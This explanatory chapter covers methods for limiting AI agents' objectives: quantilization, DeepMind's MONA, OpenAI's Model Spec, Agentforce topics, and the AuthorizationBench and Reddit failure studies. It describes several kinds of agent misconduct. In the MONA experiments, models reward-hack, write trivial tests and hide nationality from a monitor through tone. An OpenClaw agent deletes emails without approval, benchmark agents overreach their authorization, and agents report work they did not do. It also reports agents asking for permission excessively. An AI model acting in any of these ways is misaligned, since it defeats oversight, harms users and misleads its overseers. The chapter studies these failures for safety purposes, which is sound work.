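The trusted source has to be safe on average in the situation the agent faces. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody has inspected it. But the designer still has to estimate the expected harm and decide how much risk is acceptable, because quantilization provides neither number. A record of ordinary purchases might contain no disasters only because it is short.

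The condition *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 also matters, because without it, uncounted benefits can offset uncounted harm in the average. Suppose the five highest-scoring actions each do $1,000 of damage that the agent's goal doesn't count, and the other 95 each bring about $50.53 of uncounted benefit. The average cost is still $2, but the quantilizer costs the company $1,000 each time. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that only pure imitation has a guarantee if the uncounted benefits can be of any size, but that the quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy if those benefits are limited.

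The choice of distribution matters more than the randomness. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies its results on power-seeking to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution gives seizing a factory the same weight as ordering a box of pens. Choosing at random from the top 5% of actions under this distribution offers little protection, because the distribution doesn't reflect what people normally do.

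### Tests in games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for staying far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The designer wanted a high score without this trick.

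Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human games and did better by the designer's standard on every task.

The quantilizers did less well against simple imitation of all the human games. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball, so it did not predict where the method would work best. Carey's agents only approximated true quantilizers, because they had a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games instead of the full distribution of human play.

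### Training an agent to look one step ahead

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour, while *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan for reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA at Google DeepMind to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They were particularly concerned with multi-step hacks, because each step may look harmless.

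In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action if it leads to high rewards later. When the agent takes action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ, training aims to maximize

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[γ *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ² *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …],

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. MONA removes everything after the first term and adds an approval score *f*:

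*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *f*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

An overseer, either a person or another AI system, sets *f* by predicting how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful. If a strange first step would help later for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, training gives the agent no credit for it.

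Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the current reward and approval but not later ones. An agent with ordinary training has an incentive to influence them all. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

### Experiments with MONA

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. Gemini read a description of a programming problem and wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, this later reward also influenced how it wrote the tests. It learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor programs that passed them.

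With MONA, the model learned to write tests only from the score for the tests themselves. It received less of the reward measured during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from how far back training carried the rewards. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers first told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

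In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model could therefore earn more reward by conveying nationality in the rewrite without the monitor detecting it.

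Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that were identical except for nationality, the model described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's sceptically. At the second step, it used the tone to decide. The monitor found almost nothing in either version of the training, but when the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model's accuracy did not change, and it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

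The monitor's penalty seems to have contributed little to this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The third experiment used a gridworld where an agent had to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

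Farquhar and colleagues also varied the planning horizon and the accuracy of the overseer's predictions here. As the horizon grew, the agent went from failing the task to doing it properly, and then to blocking the camera. When the overseer's predictions were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

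### Where approval should come from

Basing approval on actual outcomes avoids relying on an overseer's predictions, which can be wrong, but it can also reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the fixed copy decide correctly. The approval score rewarded this hack even though the agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later steps.

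Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks sensible beforehand. The overseer may consult experts or a prediction market, which combines many people's bets on an outcome. But as the predictors improve, they may foresee that a hack will produce a high reward and raise their prediction without saying why, in which case the overseer would approve a plan that nobody had explained.

This restriction can make an agent less capable. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for a time when people can no longer detect most reward hacks. They consider it unnecessary for systems of early 2025, for which they recommend more monitoring instead.

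MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Designers have to choose steps that are small enough for the overseer to judge and that can't individually do unacceptable damage. A model may also have learned longer-term aims before MONA training began, and MONA only avoids rewarding them.

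In the shop, an overseer who had never heard of the anti-fraud rule would approve the fifth refund, because it settles the complaint. An agent trained on real outcomes might eventually learn to avoid such refunds, if a closed account reduced its later reward. A MONA agent would not learn this from the closure, because its training leaves out what happens the next day by design, so somebody would have to tell the overseer about the rule.

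## Instructions and training as limits on what an agent pursues

A company that rents a language model can rarely change how the model learns or chooses, so it limits the agent's objective mainly by telling the agent what to do. The model's provider also trains the model to follow instructions and stay within them. Both limits depend on the model's compliance.

### Who sets the objective

An agent usually takes its objective from several people. In the shop, a customer makes a request, such as "Sort out my broken kettle". The shop's developer has also described the agent's job and the shop's rules in a *system prompt*, text that the software puts at the start of every conversation. These instructions can conflict, so the provider trains the model to rank them.

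OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user come next, in that order, followed by guidelines that the context can override without an explicit instruction. Web pages, files and tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives it to them.

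Within this ranking, a job description can limit an agent's objective without forbidding anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model that it is an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. The developer never mentioned sports, but the model should decline and offer cooking help, because the request goes against the spirit of the job. The limit is only as definite as the description, so the recipe agent might treat planning a week's meals, and perhaps ordering the groceries, as part of its job.

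The 2025 version has a further rule, "No other objectives", which lets the model pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. OpenAI rules out self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, gathering computing power or login details, earning revenue for OpenAI, and enforcing the law or morality. The shop agent's survey of kettle sales would break this rule, because nobody asked for it and no complaint required it.

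### Job definitions in Agentforce

In Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building customer-service and sales agents, an administrator divides the agent's work into jobs, which Salesforce has called *topics*. Each topic has a description, a scope, written instructions and a list of actions. When a customer writes, a language model compares the message with the descriptions and picks a topic. The agent then works from that topic's instructions and chooses among that topic's actions.

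The shop could create a topic called "Damaged goods". Its scope might read "Your job is only to resolve complaints about items that arrived broken", and its actions might be `read_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The scope limits the agent's objective, and it works only if the model interprets it as the shop intended. The list limits the agent's actions, and software enforces it. A persuasive customer might get the agent to discuss the best kettle for a large family, but could not get it to call `issue_voucher`, because the platform doesn't offer that action under this topic.

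The written scope is less firm than the list of actions, which is easy to miss because an administrator fills in both while setting up the same topic. The list also depends partly on the model's judgement, because the agent gets the wrong set of actions if the model assigns a message to the wrong topic. Administrators can reduce this risk by adding conditions that software checks, such as requiring customers to prove their identity before refunds become available. But if `read_order` accepts any order number, neither the scope nor the list stops the agent from reading several hundred strangers' orders.

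### An order to wait for approval

An instruction is text that the model takes into account when it chooses its next action. It makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but it does not check the action the model chooses. A policy engine, a sandbox or an automatic reviewer examines the action itself. If a prohibited action would go ahead whenever the model overlooked the instruction, the company has stated a limit without enforcing it.

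An incident in February 2026 shows the difference. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It began deleting emails. Yue wrote on the social network X that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

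She said the same setup had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox, she said, was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and the summary left out her order to wait. If so, the agent kept tidying after the order was no longer in the text it was working from, and this failure required neither a hidden aim nor an attacker.

Yue could have allowed the agent only to read and label mail, or given it a delete tool that held each deletion until she confirmed it. Either control would still have worked after the instruction was lost, because neither depends on the instruction.

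### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

Providers train their models so that customers don't have to spell out every limit. OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Such judgement should help with vague requests, but it also gives an agent more room to misjudge what its user would want.

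The new version therefore keeps firm limits on agents. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a report by the French technology site Clubic, describes an example in which a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model must propose a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations. It must never exceed these limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

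The 2025 version defines such a *scope of autonomy* in more detail. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask, so it combines objective limits with effect limits. OpenAI also suggested keeping the scope as a structured record, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. The $4,000 budget stated in the conversation is only an instruction, but it becomes a spending cap if the payment software reads the maximum-cost field and blocks spending above it.

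Within the agreed scope, the 2025 version requires the model to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action in proportion to its objective. The model should prefer changes it can easily undo, and make a backup or do a trial run before a change it can't. In one example, similar to the request that went wrong for Yue, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model should offer to show a list before it unsubscribes from anything, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

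In 2025 the rule on side effects was a root rule. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version makes it a user-level principle and adds clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. In 2025 OpenAI defined a user-level principle as a default that users and developers can explicitly override. By that definition, a company can now instruct its agent to delete old promotions outright.

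Other examples in the new version concern instructions that seem to allow too much. Clubic describes one in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The invented bereavement seems to be one of these examples. It is much less obvious whether an agent with a $4,000 budget may pay for a refundable room that costs $300 more than the cheapest one.

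### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgement and less on a ranked list of rules. Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious professional, whose standards include staying within what they have been asked and authorized to do. When Claude works on its own, the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a potentially destructive action. Anthropic would rather Claude report that it cannot complete a task as specified than work around a safeguard.

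The two companies' rules would mostly lead the shop's agent to behave the same way. Under both, it should settle the complaint, avoid surprises and ask before doing anything drastic. But both documents describe the behaviour the companies are aiming for, and publishing them doesn't alone make a model behave that way.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why its models depart from the Spec's rules. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Spec.

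OpenAI uses Model Spec Evals to measure how far its models depart from the Model Spec. The evals are a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible. Newer models follow the Spec more closely in these tests. OpenAI attributes this mainly to real improvement, and to a small extent to judging older models by more recent rules.

### AuthorizationBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how well models stay within a task when only instructions and training limit them. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and turned each into a task in a simulated environment. They then made 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The resulting benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and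 healthcare.

Each task has an *authorization contract*

𝒜 = (*I*, *C*, *O*),

where *I* is the user's instruction, *C* is a set of completion criteria and *O* is a set of actions outside the authorization. A run is complete if it meets at least one criterion in *C*. It counts as overreach if the agent performs at least one action in *O*. TraceGrant uses its contracts to block calls, but Zhang and colleagues use theirs only to score a run afterwards, and the agent sees only *I*.

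In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. It completes the task but also overreaches, and it would have overreached even without the sensitive code, because the user never authorized it to post.

The researchers left the actions in *O* technically possible but made sure the agent could finish the task without them. Every task puts some pressure on the agent. The instruction may be vague, an urgent item may sit next to the assigned one, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In some tasks, a large volume of material buries an early detail about the limits, much as Yue's inbox did. In 118 tasks, the pressure is malicious, such as a prompt injection or a forged approval. The agent can question a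 simulated user, who answers truthfully, never volunteers a warning and refuses any action in *O*.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each of the 24 configurations ran once per task, for 6,864 runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs and agreed with a human annotator about overreach in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

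The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. In OpenAI's harness at high effort, the rate was 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.6% for GLM 5.3, the lowest and highest of the 24. The rate also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overreaching in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Overreach was about as common in runs where the agent completed the task (19.1%) as in all runs.

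Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. That conclusion is too strong, because they built every task around a pressure to overreach and removed permissions that might have blocked it. Most everyday tasks are probably easier. But the score covers only the actions listed in *O*, so it misses any overreach the researchers did not foresee.

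The table shows four comparisons within the results.

| Comparison | Overreach in the first group | Overreach in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach would do direct harm, or would not | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Malicious injection, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Low reasoning effort, or high | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

The comparison of harm uses 91 pairs of matching tasks. In each pair, overreach would directly harm someone's safety, privacy, finances or similar interests in one task but not in the other. The difference in overreach rates between the two groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Tasks without direct harm produced 36.6% of all overreach in the benchmark, and an evaluation based only on harmful results would have counted those runs as safe.

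Across 87 matching pairs, ordinary pressure led to more overreach than malicious injections did (*p* = 0.002). This may be partly because developers have trained models for years to recognize injections, while a colleague's friendly suggestion, or a second messy folder next to the one the user mentioned, looks like part of the job.

The rates for low and high reasoning effort were nearly identical, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume that more reasoning will keep its agent within bounds.

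Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overreached less, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and field. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents themselves decided when to ask. Some tasks may have had limits that were easy to notice, which would lead an agent both to ask and to hold back. Agents asked a question in 313 of the runs with overreach, but in 214 of these every question came after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it.

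The simulated user also refused every unauthorized action the agent proposed, whereas the people in Yan's study often approved overreach, so asking real users might prevent fewer unauthorized actions.

### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents rather than on benchmarks, which test failures that their designers have thought of. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded general complaints and tasks that were too hard for the agent. They read a sample of the posts, then used a language model to classify the rest. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

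| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running after progress has stopped |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports work that it did not do |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Works outside the task or takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
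| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals data to someone outside the session |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passes a check without doing the job |

Several of these groups involve limits on objectives. Work outside the task made up 7.5% of reported failures, and ignored instructions another 13.0%. The largest category, at 15.4%, was continuing without making progress. One user counted 294 attempts by an agent to stop itself. A satisficer's threshold would not help an agent like this, because it defines when a result is good enough but not when to give up on getting one.

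In 1.2% of the reports, users had the opposite problem because an agent kept asking for permission when it should have gone ahead. A company that responds to overreach by telling its agent to check everything will see more of this, and users who face constant questions may stop reading them.

The shares describe what people post about, mostly in programming communities, not how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues therefore also showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, each of whom considered five categories. The most common categories on Reddit were not the ones these users had met most often. Of the 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it, while four of 17 had experienced deceptive optimization. Participants thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice, so the rarer categories may be more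 common than either source suggests.

### Targets that compete with limits

Deceptive optimization often begins with a performance target. One Reddit user judged an agent by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets, and the agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. The target, which was the part of the objective that the user measured, belonged to the agent's objective as much as any instruction about treating customers well.

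*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Miles Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of pressure in 40 workplace scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking a legal, ethical or safety constraint. In one version the instructions demand the result, and in the other the target only rewards it. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. When the researchers later asked the models to assess what had happened, some condemned the same actions, so they could evidently recognize the violations but still committed them while pursuing the target.

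Newer models may do better, and the scenarios were designed to make the conflict sharp, but the shop could create a milder version of it by accident. If its system prompt tells the agent to refund only damaged goods and also to keep customer satisfaction above 95%, the agent has a reason to believe every customer who reports a broken kettle. The shop could remove the target from the prompt and measure satisfaction without telling the agent, or keep the target and have software require a photograph of the damage before each refund.

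### What behaviour can show about an objective

Good behaviour in tests does not prove that an agent has the intended objective. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and may then behave differently in a new situation. The reward function *r* from the opening section makes the difficulty precise. Let *a*ᵣ(*q*) be the action that best serves *r* in state *q*, and let *Q* be the set of states that the testers have tried. If

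*a*ᵣ(*q*) = *a*ᵣ′(*q*) for every *q* in *Q*,

then no result from those tests can tell an agent that pursues *r* from one that pursues *r*′.

Suppose *r* rewards settling complaints within the shop's rules, and *r*′ rewards settling them without any breach the staff notice. While an employee checks every refund, both objectives favor the same actions, so another thousand checked refunds would not distinguish the two. The shop has to find a situation in which they favor different actions, such as a day when the agent has good reason to believe nobody is checking.

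AuthorizationBench pairs cases where overreach is harmful with matching cases where it is harmless. An agent that holds back only to avoid harm should overreach more often in the harmless cases, while an agent that respects its authorization should overreach equally rarely in both. Gemini 3.8 Flash overreached in 24.4% of the harmless cases and 17.9% of the harmful ones, a significant difference, so its restraint seems to depend partly on the harm. The other three models showed no significant difference, which is consistent with respecting their authorization but equally consistent with misreading their instructions whatever the stakes.

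Mistakes of that kind are hard to distinguish from unwanted objectives. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find the current quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there before it ran out of steps. It may have been pursuing something else, or it may have been searching badly for the figure. Yue's agent is similarly hard to interpret, because it would have deleted the same emails whether it had lost her order or decided to ignore it.

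Chance also affects whether an agent overreaches. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. The agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. It completed the task within its authorization all three times in only 63.6% of them. One run without overreach is therefore weak evidence even of what the same agent will do the next time it attempts the same task.

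Tests are also less informative if a model can recognize them and behaves better when it does. OpenAI addresses this in its 2025 rules by instructing the model to act as if side effects are real, even when it is probably in a simulation. But this is an instruction too, and testers can't confirm that a model follows it from its behavior in tests alone.
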